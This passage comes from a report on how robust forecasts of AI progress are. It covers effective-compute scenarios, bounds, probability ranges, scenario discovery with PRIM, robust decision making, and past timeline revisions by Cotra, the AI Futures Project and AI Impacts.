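|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | Fast | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Five years | Slow | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Two years | Fast | 2.9 | 11.7 | 5.9 | 14.7 |
| Two years | Slow | 7.3 | 19.0 | 10.3 | 22.0 |

### Running every combination

With only eight scenarios, a forecaster can check a claim against all of them. The near milestone arrives within eleven years in every scenario. The far milestone arrives within twenty years in all but one, the scenario that combines a short boom, slow methods and a halt.

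The near milestone also comes before the far one in all eight cases, but this is not evidence about AI. Effective compute never falls in the example, so it has to pass 1,000 times today's level before it reaches 100,000 times.

The time between the two milestones is more informative. A halt doesn't change it, because the halt always starts before the near milestone arrives. But the interval ranges from 1.4 to 11.7 years, mostly because the length of the boom varies, so it is robust to policy but not to investment.

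Forecasters have to run scenarios that combine several delays, because the separate delays don't add up to the combined one. In the fastest scenario, the far milestone arrives after 3.6 years. A shorter boom alone adds 8.1 years, slow methods alone add 1.2 and a halt alone adds 3. Adding these delays to the original 3.6 years gives 15.9 years, well within the deadline. Running all three together gives 22.0 years, because slow methods add much more time once compute growth has slowed.

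Adding parameters soon produces too many combinations to reason through by hand. A review of scenario methods by Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, puts the limit at about four to six parameters. It describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield whose variables gave 486 combinations. Instead of working through them all, Hua and Belfield mostly judged the law against one variable at a time, which can hide interactions like the one that produces the 22 years above.

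In another study, Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which gave 15,116,544 combinations, too many for a person to read. They surveyed experts and had a computer reduce the combinations to four scenarios that represented clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do.

Even a complete grid of millions of simulated cases covers only the settings someone chose. In the worst row of the table, any halt longer than about one year means missing the twenty-year deadline, but a grid with only halts of zero and three years can't show where that threshold lies.

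The share of failing cases is also not a probability, because the table includes only extreme settings and so gives them far too much weight. One in eight cases in the table misses the deadline, but if the boom, the methods and the halt could each take any value between their two settings, with all values equally likely, only about 0.3 per cent of combinations would.

### Forecasting against effective compute

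The near milestone arrives in 2.1 to 10.3 years, depending on the scenario, but it always requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. A forecaster can therefore use a change of variable, forecasting capability as a function of effective compute instead of time. She uses data on past models to estimate what AI can do at each level of effective compute, and separately calculates when each scenario reaches that level. If a government announces a halt, she has to recalculate the dates but can keep her capability estimates. The AI Futures Model also treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute.

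Some of this stability results from the definitions used. If researchers calculate algorithmic efficiency from coding scores, two models with the same coding score automatically have the same effective compute.

A fair test would use a different skill. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed to train a model to a given level of coding by a factor of 100, but cut the compute needed for a given level of robot control by only a factor of five. A model trained with ten times as much compute as its predecessor then has 1,000 times as much effective compute for coding and 50 times as much for robotics. No single scale fits both skills, and if researchers concentrated on code, the robotics milestone would move relative to the coding one.

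Effective compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer a question. If a model can do more when it reasons for longer, a scenario with plentiful chips could have more capable AI at the same level of effective compute.

Even if the relationship holds perfectly, anyone who needs a date, such as a school system planning for 2046, has to convert effective compute back into years, which brings back all the differences between scenarios.

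### Bounds that no scenario escapes

A forecaster can often set an upper or lower limit on a quantity without estimating it. In the example, training compute and methods each multiply effective compute by at most five a year, so it never grows more than 25-fold a year and no scenario reaches the far milestone in under 3.6 years. The slowest of the eight scenarios still reaches about 46,000 times today's effective compute by year twenty, so all eight grow by at least that much.

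These bounds depend on which scenarios are listed. If methods could improve twice as fast as compute, measured in powers of ten, the far milestone could arrive after 2.4 years.

Bounds from arithmetic or physics are stronger because they also cover scenarios that nobody thought of. For example, the size of the world economy limits spending on AI. Elapsed time can also be a limit. If doctors enrol patients in 2030 and follow them for thirty years, no AI system can finish that study by 2046.

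The usual problem with bounds is that they are too loose to be useful. In the example, the fastest scenario reaches about 26 billion times today's effective compute after twenty years. A forecast of "between 46,000 and 26 billion times today's level" is correct in every scenario but would hardly help anyone plan.

A bound can also apply to the wrong quantity. AI might predict the thirty-year study's result from other data, letting doctors know whether the treatment works long before the study ends.

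### Ranges over sets of probabilities

Forecasters who can't agree on a probability for each scenario may still agree on a range of reasonable probabilities. They can then calculate and report the lowest and highest probabilities that those ranges imply for a claim. This is a compromise between Schneider, who wanted to assign probabilities to scenarios, and Grübler and Nakicenovic, who thought doing so was misleading.

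Suppose a group of forecasters accepts any probability from 30 to 70 per cent for a short boom, from 40 to 60 per cent for slow methods and from 10 to 30 per cent for a halt. The far milestone misses the twenty-year deadline only if all three happen. If the three are independent, the chance of a miss is at least 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 1.2 per cent, and at most 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 12.6 per cent. Despite its disagreements, the group can therefore put the probability of the milestone arriving within twenty years at 87 to 99 per cent.

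The probability of reaching the far milestone within ten years is much less certain, anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The milestone meets this deadline after every five-year boom and misses it after every two-year boom, so its probability is that of a five-year boom. More research on algorithms or policy wouldn't narrow the range.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a halt could scare investors and end the boom. If the forecasters know nothing about how the three events are related, the chance that all of them happen could be anywhere from zero to 30 per cent, the highest probability they accept for a halt. The range for the twenty-year claim widens to 70–100 per cent.

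The results also depend on which probabilities the group admits. It learns nothing if it admits everything from 0 to 100 per cent, while a narrow range gives a precise answer that mostly repeats the group's opinion. One member with an extreme view can set the end of a range, so a group that publishes a range should give its reasons for both ends. Readers may mistake the midpoint for a best estimate, which this method doesn't provide.

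### Scenario discovery

*Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes scenario discovery as a way to find the future conditions that could make a policy unacceptable, so that people can hedge against them. The same method works for finding the conditions under which a forecast would fail.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a model many times, drawing each input from across its plausible range.
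2. Label each run according to whether the claim holds or fails.
3. Search for a simple set of conditions that most of the failing runs meet and few of the others do.

For the last step, Bryant and Lempert (2010) used the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. PRIM searches for a box, which is a set of limits on the inputs, such as "a boom of less than three years and a halt of more than one". At first, the box contains every run. PRIM tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each input's range, keeps the cut that most concentrates the failing runs in the box, and repeats. TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for exploring models, describes a version in which the analyst controls the thickness of the slices. Thin slices make the search "patient" because no single cut discards many runs.

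Afterwards, the analyst can loosen any limit that is tighter than necessary. PRIM can then set aside the runs in the finished box and search the rest for another box.

Two measures describe the quality of a box:

coverage = failing runs in the box / all failing runs

density = failing runs in the box / all runs in the box

High coverage means that the conditions explain most of the failures. High density means that the claim usually fails when the conditions hold.

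In the eight-scenario example, a box with no limits has a coverage of 100 per cent and a density of 12.5 per cent. Limiting the box to scenarios with a short boom raises density to 25 per cent, adding slow methods raises it to 50 per cent, and adding a halt raises it to 100 per cent. Coverage stays at 100 per cent throughout. The forecast that the far milestone arrives within twenty years therefore fails only if investment, algorithms and policy all turn out badly for progress.

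That result is visible in the table without a search. The search becomes useful when inputs can take many values, as in the version where only 0.3 per cent of combinations fail. The next table shows three boxes for that version. "Growth of methods" means the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of training compute, both in powers of ten.

| Length of boom | Growth of methods | Length of halt | Coverage | Density |
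|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2.39 years | Under 0.61 | Over 1 year | 100% | 16% |
| Under 2.2 years | Under 0.55 | Over 2 years | 62% | 83% |
| Under 2.125 years | Under 0.535 | Over 2.35 years | 21% | 100% |

No box does well on both measures, because the inputs can offset each other. A slightly longer boom still leads to failure if the halt is longer too, so the boundary between success and failure slopes, and a box can't follow it because its sides are parallel to the axes. An analyst who wants early warning of every possible failure would choose high coverage, while one who wants to describe a typical failure would probably prefer the middle row.

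Scenarios should also be simple. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software guide with an example modelled on Bryant and Lempert's work, starts with 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The first box in the example has a density of 100 per cent and a coverage of 51 per cent, but it restricts six inputs. A minister would struggle to remember a scenario with six conditions and to watch for it.

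According to *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), PRIM also tends to overfit, which means that some limits reflect accidents of the sample. Bryant and Lempert address this by testing each limit statistically to estimate how easily chance alone could have produced such a concentration of failing runs. The 2018 presentation adds that PRIM can miss the best box, because it picks the best cut at each step even though a poorer cut might lead to a better result later. Running the algorithm on different subsets of the inputs reduces this risk.

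Rare failures make overfitting worse. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, 1,000 runs would contain about three failures, which is far too few to locate a boundary. The forecaster would need about 100,000 runs, or would have to sample more heavily where failures seem likely.

The conditions also depend on the deadline. The claim that the far milestone arrives within eighteen years fails in two of the eight scenarios, both with a short boom and slow methods. The conditions then no longer include a halt, although the effect of a halt hasn't changed. The search is worth repeating with several deadlines before anyone tells a government that its policy does or doesn't matter.

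### When a tenfold measurement error matters

In METR's summary of its time-horizon research, Bloom and colleagues make an influential claim about robustness that doesn't involve scenarios. They say that forecasts of when capabilities will arrive are relatively robust even to large measurement errors. If the measured horizons are wrong by a factor of ten, arrival dates change by only about two years.

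The reasoning is short. If the horizon doubles every D months, an error by a factor of k moves a date by

D × log₂ k

A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about 23 months if each doubling takes seven months, or about 13 months if each takes four.

Errors of this size are realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. Timing contractors instead of maintainers could therefore change the measured horizon by about a factor of ten. Requiring a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50 per cent shortens the horizon by a factor of four to six, which delays a forecast date by 14 to 18 months if the horizon doubles every seven months.

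There is also good reason to trust the trend in models' time horizons more than their level. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so an unusually easy sample of tasks makes every model's horizon too long. If the sample lengthens them all by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same.

However, the formula uses the doubling time that applies when the milestone is near, which may be very different from today's. If the horizon takes two years to double by then, a tenfold error moves the date by 6.6 years. The eight-scenario example has the same problem. If the far milestone needs ten times as much effective compute as the forecaster thought, it arrives 0.7 years later in the fastest scenario and 5.9 years later in the slowest.

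The effect can also be lopsided. With a two-year boom, fast methods and no halt, the near milestone arrives after 2.9 years, just after growth slows. It arrives 1.5 years earlier if it needs a tenth of the assumed effective compute, but 4.4 years later if it needs ten times as much. A symmetrical error bar around the date would be misleading, because the lower requirement would be met during the boom and the higher one during the slower growth that follows.

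The argument also covers only errors that affect long and short tasks equally. An error that varies with task length changes the slope of the trend as well as its level. When METR's researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. They suspect that the benchmark underestimates how long the easiest problems take, which would make weaker models' horizons too short and growth look too fast.

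METR's claim is sound for forecasts a few years ahead, while the trend lasts, but it gives little support to a date in the 2040s. By then growth may be slower, and errors in the slope will have built up over twenty years.

### Robust forecasts and robust decisions

A decision is robust if it works reasonably well across many scenarios compared with the alternatives. It doesn't require a robust forecast. In the example, the time to the far milestone ranges from 3.6 to 22 years, yet a plan might still do tolerably well across that whole range.

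Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out under that name in 2003. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain that the method replaces the usual attempt to describe a single best-estimate future. Analysts start with the strategies people are considering and simulate each one in many plausible futures. They then use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a strategy does badly, and try to improve it. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

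Analysts often compare strategies by their regret, the difference between how well a strategy does in a given future and how well the best available strategy would have done there:

regret = best possible result in that future − result of the chosen strategy

Suppose a government is planning an institute to test advanced AI systems. It can build the whole institute now, wait ten years, or start with a small team and expand if compute keeps growing quickly. The scores below, which are invented, measure the institute's usefulness minus its cost.

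| Strategy | Score, five-year boom | Score, two-year boom | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| Wait ten years | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Start small and expand | 75 | 70 | 15 |

Starting small is never the best choice in hindsight, but it has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the highest average score whenever the probability of a five-year boom is between 13 and 57 per cent. The forecasters in the earlier example accepted probabilities from 30 to 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, building now scores higher on average, by 78 points to 73.5, so a robust decision can still score lower on average than an alternative if one of the more extreme opinions is right.

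One weakness of regret is that it depends on which strategies are compared, because adding a better one increases the regret of the others. Another is that minimising the largest regret gives great weight to the worst future for each strategy, however unlikely that future is. RAND's analysts therefore often look for strategies whose regret stays below an acceptable level in as many futures as possible.

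A climate study by Robalino and Lempert (2000) shows that a decision can be robust even when the forecast is not. They compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, both together and neither. They ran a model with thirty uncertain inputs for 1,611 plausible futures. All matched the previous fifty years of economic history, but their emissions in the mid-twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes with subsidies still had lower regret than taxes alone in most of the futures. The exceptions were those where climate damage was small and new technology spread fairly easily. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for a counterexample among the inputs they had not examined, and it found none.

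The philosopher Toby Ord applies similar thinking to AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, though he does use probabilities. He argues that well-informed people disagree so much about when transformative AI will arrive that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. By "transformative" he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

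Ord concludes that governments and academics should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five, so a book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which counts in favour of quick projects.

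That advice depends on his probabilities. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 60 per cent, the book would keep only 40 per cent of its value. It would then have to be 2.5 times as valuable as an immediate project, instead of 1.25 times, to be the better choice. Some projects would still be valuable enough, since Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. His recommendation for the field as a whole depends less on these probabilities, because a large community can support both quick and slow projects, while an individual often has to choose.

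Ord also points out that a late arrival would happen in a very different world. By 2035 there could be other leading AI companies, different governments and a stronger Chinese chip industry. Plans built around today's companies and politicians are therefore less robust than they look, even if they allow for uncertainty about the date.

Sarma and colleagues apply "robust" to both forecasts and decisions. They rate robustness as high for trends in compute and for capital investment, medium for the continuation of scaling laws (the regular relationships between compute, data and performance), and low for specific dates. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts a date. They also call some policies robust across scenarios, such as building technical expertise in government, evaluating AI systems, tracking trends and maintaining international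 forums. They think strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if powerful AI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to employment only if it arrives late.

According to the review's disclosure, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting, while the researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. More important for its conclusions, the review doesn't simulate the policies or calculate their regret. Its lists are reasonable judgements that nobody has yet put through the kind of test Robalino and Lempert used. The researchers concede that many of the preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, so even the policies they call robust fail in at least one scenario.

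Plans that adapt to events can also fail if nobody notices the signal or acts on it. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when, for example, AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks or do more than half of AI research. But they observe that AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically. If the government in the example started small and then failed to expand during a five-year boom, its institute might score 30 instead of 75. The largest regret of starting small would then be 60, twice that of building everything now.

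## Testing claims of robustness against past forecasts

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2046 against events, but forecasters revise their forecasts, and a robust feature should survive new data and new equations. The size of a revision also shows whether the original range was wide enough. For example, a forecaster who gives a milestone a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 should see at most a one-in-five chance that she will later raise that estimate to 50 per cent or more. If she thought the chance was higher, those cases alone would put her present probability above 10 per cent.

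### Cotra's brain-based forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated when developers could afford the compute to train transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises her definition as AI that produces a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute needed to train a neural network that does as much computation as the human brain. She used several reference points, or anchors, because nobody knows which comparison is right. One anchor counted the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. Others differed in how far ahead the AI must plan, from seconds to years. She took a weighted average of the anchors and calculated when spending, cheaper chips and better methods would meet the requirement, which gave a median of 2050.

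Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a 2025 review by John Crox that compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, with later estimates from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

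Over five years, the error in training compute adds up to a factor of less than 4, and the error in algorithmic efficiency to a factor of about 65. (The later estimate of efficiency is itself uncertain, since published figures differ widely.)

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. In that study, a 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than a 2012 model to perform equally well, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise the training of something nobody has trained yet. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. The rest arose because methods for the most advanced models improved faster than methods for classifying images. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other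 main input.

The choice of anchor hardly affected the median, though many critics focused on the anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the result. A simplified calculation shows why. If a milestone needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI had in 2020, reaching it takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years at either rate.

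The report gave a probability below 10 per cent to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that its range of dates was too narrow because it used single values instead of distributions for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. The input with the largest error therefore added too little to the stated uncertainty.

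A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes another way to handle such sensitivity. They had written a report in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. They stated this in the introduction and focused the rest of the report on a flowchart of possible pathways.

### Davidson's revision

Davidson's model added the feedback from AI to AI research, which moved the median about ten years earlier, from 2050 to 2040 according to the AI Futures Project and from 2053 to 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date became 2030. On Astral Codex Ten's figures, the change of model accounts for ten years of the shift and the new inputs for thirteen.

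That division depends on the order of the changes. According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's original model very close to today's forecasts. The feedback therefore shortens the forecast by much less if one updates the inputs first. Some of the ten years could also come from different definitions, since Cotra forecast transformative AI and Davidson forecast artificial general intelligence.

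Crox's new inputs include both observations and projections based on what AI companies plan to do over the next few years. His result of 2030 is also a forecast, so it can show how sensitive the earlier date was but not that the earlier date was wrong.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later within two years. The table tracks Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts, which have usually been the group's earliest.

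| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

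According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year, while other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. *AI 2027* was therefore never a median forecast for the whole team.

In December 2025, the group's new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its old one had. The forecasters' own views changed less. Kokotajlo explained, as quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, that their dates had been later than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still".

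About three of the five years came from new equations and two from changed inputs. Only 0.6 years came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The new model gave a 9 per cent chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

The next revisions went the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, three months after the new model appeared. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

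A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If current uplift were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date would be September 2027. If it were 1.04, close to his lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

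The time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project called a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, which fed the same simulation. The group also acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

That agreement ended after METR's report on Anthropic. In November, Lifland and colleagues used the report to estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The three methods had agreed on a date, but they shared a model that was probably wrong about the next three months.

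When the group kept only the simulation runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Much of the evidence behind these dates comes from one company, Anthropic, and METR's range for the total acceleration was wide.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland's 10th percentile for the automated coder was mid-2027. In the November revision, he expects the more demanding superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so his median for the automated coder must have moved close to that 10th percentile in eleven months. A well-calibrated forecaster should rarely move a median that far.

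Lifland had tried to allow for mistakes in the model by making his personal forecasts later than its output. This helped with the old model, and in August he did it again, by a smaller amount. In November the evidence pointed to earlier dates, so the same correction made his forecast worse.

The 2026 revisions don't divide neatly into changes in data and changes in structure. In November, the group considered changes to both the inputs and the equations but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. Changes in definition may also have contributed to the revisions. Before August, some members assumed no deliberate slowdown, although the group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for one. Since then, the group has assumed no slowdown for all of its dates.

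### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys large numbers of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

These changes are more similar when measured as waiting times. The wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 to 93. Both fell by slightly more than a third. The two milestones stayed in the same order, and the ratio between the waits stayed roughly the same.

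A survey has no model structure, so the shift must come from new information, different respondents or different questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys and are the obvious candidates for new information, but the medians alone aren't enough to show that they caused the shift.

Survey researchers can ask for the probability that a milestone will arrive by a given year, or for the year by which it will have a given probability of arriving. Differences in framing like this can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the median moved between surveys. If both surveys used the same mixture of questions, wording doesn't explain the change, but it still makes the 2047 median very uncertain.

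The next table summarises how far each shift can be divided by cause.

| Revision | Shift | New data or inputs | New model structure | Definition or wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report to Davidson's updated model | 23 years earlier | About 13 years | About 10 years | Milestones differ; effect unknown |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Up to 5 years later | About 2 years | About 3 years | None; same milestone |
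| Kokotajlo, December 2025 to November 2026 | About 4 years earlier | Not separable | Not separable | Effect of the no-slowdown condition unknown |
| AI Impacts, 2022 to 2023 | 13 and 48 years earlier | Probably most of it | None | 10–15 years between framings |

### Which features survived

Past forecasts of growth in training compute held up well. Cotra and Davidson came close in predicting companies' willingness to spend and the price of compute, and much of their remaining error came from ignoring longer training runs. This supports forecasts of compute over about five years. Projections further ahead have been less stable. The AI Futures Project lowered its projected growth in December 2025, but by the following August Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, expected more capital spending than he had in December.

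Capability also kept rising with effective compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's report partly because he expected a new paradigm to make its calculations obsolete. Astral Codex Ten argues that no such paradigm shift has occurred, although time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when models started to use more compute while answering.

Claims that only set a bound did better than predictions of specific dates. Cold Takes, a blog that explained Cotra's report to general readers, picked out conclusions that depended on fewer of the report's assumptions. One was that, at the report's growth rates, even its highest compute requirements would probably become affordable this century. Effective compute has since grown much faster than the report assumed, so that conclusion is now safer, but the report's median of 2050 looks too late.

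The order of milestones is harder to judge because the milestones' definitions determine much of it. A superhuman AI researcher can do all AI research, including the coding, so it can't come before the automated coder. Where definitions don't determine the order, forecasts have done less well. *AI 2027* described coding automation in early 2026 and a Chinese effort to consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project considers the first prediction very accurate and the second a miss.

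The order in which AI masters coding and research taste is also uncertain. In the group's model, AI automates coding before it matches the best human research taste, but preliminary, unpublished tests suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that result holds up, AI may have reached expert-level taste before it could replace a company's coding staff.

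Forecasters kept long right tails through several revisions. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still gave a 6 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would not exist in 2050. In August 2026 Halstead thought the model's probability of nearly 90 per cent for an automated coder by January 2035 was too high and lowered it to 80 per cent. The tail also changes with the median. When progress looks slower, the AI Futures Project expects to become less confident, because the uncertainty spreads over more years. An early arrival wouldn't prove the tail was too long, since an outcome with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. Events have tested the left tail more severely, and both Cotra's report and the August 2026 model gave little probability to what followed.

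### Accuracy over short and long periods

Expert panels don't yet have a useful track record of forecasting general AI. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. Correctly forecasting benchmark results a year ahead would help, but it would mainly test whether forecasters can extend a current trend.

The grading of *AI 2027* shows how much a short-range score depends on what it includes. One early assessment put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Laboratory revenue was at 80 per cent of the prediction, while AI's boost to research was at 17 per cent. The AI 2027 team replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By August the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90 per cent, and in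 November it estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The boost to research had gone from furthest behind to ahead, but part of that change may be due to measurement, because the November estimate came from METR's evidence and the earlier ones were the group's own.

For longer periods, the best evidence comes from outside AI. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters in both years estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and those in 1997 also estimated which borders would change or which regions would secede.

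The study used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Average Brier score | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

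Errors grew with the forecast period in both subjects, but about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Nuclear experts beat the other forecasters, a rule that predicted no change, and a rule that gave every country the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over 25 years, but only in some subjects.

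The evidence is thin, since 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues tested how far the result depended on chance by rescoring the forecasts against events that didn't happen. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

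The study also chose things that change slowly, requiring that between 5 and 25 per cent of cases change over 25 years so that the questions were neither too easy nor too hard. AI capability changes much faster, so the results give little reason to expect similar accuracy in forecasts of a time horizon or a milestone date. They are more relevant to slow political questions, such as whether a country will join a treaty that limits compute.

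Tetlock and colleagues also describe a consistency check that doesn't require waiting for the outcome. People tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates. If the chance of an event is 10 per cent in every five-year period, its chance over twenty years is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. A forecaster who gives 10 per cent for five years and 15 per cent for twenty years should have a reason to expect the risk to fall.

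### What no past forecast can settle

No current model of AI progress is old enough for its twenty-year forecasts to be checked. Cotra's report won't be twenty years old until 2040, and the AI Futures Model won't be until 2045. Some older forecasts also compared computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted artificial general intelligence for 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record compared with what others probably expected at the time. But Moravec's first prediction was wrong, and the others agree with present forecasts but can't yet be checked against what happens.

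Many old forecasts are impossible to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise, and that people may stop measuring a quantity reliably before the forecast comes due. AI time horizons have already become too long for one of METR's task sets to measure, so there may be no agreed way to check a forecast of the horizon in 2046.

Claims of robustness are also hard to test because they compare several scenarios, and only one will happen. If governments never cap compute, nobody will observe what AI could have done in 2046 under a cap. Forecasters can still test the parts of their models that don't depend on the cap, such as how fast methods improve or how capability changes with effective compute. Cotra published separate growth rates for compute and algorithms, so others could find her largest error within five years.
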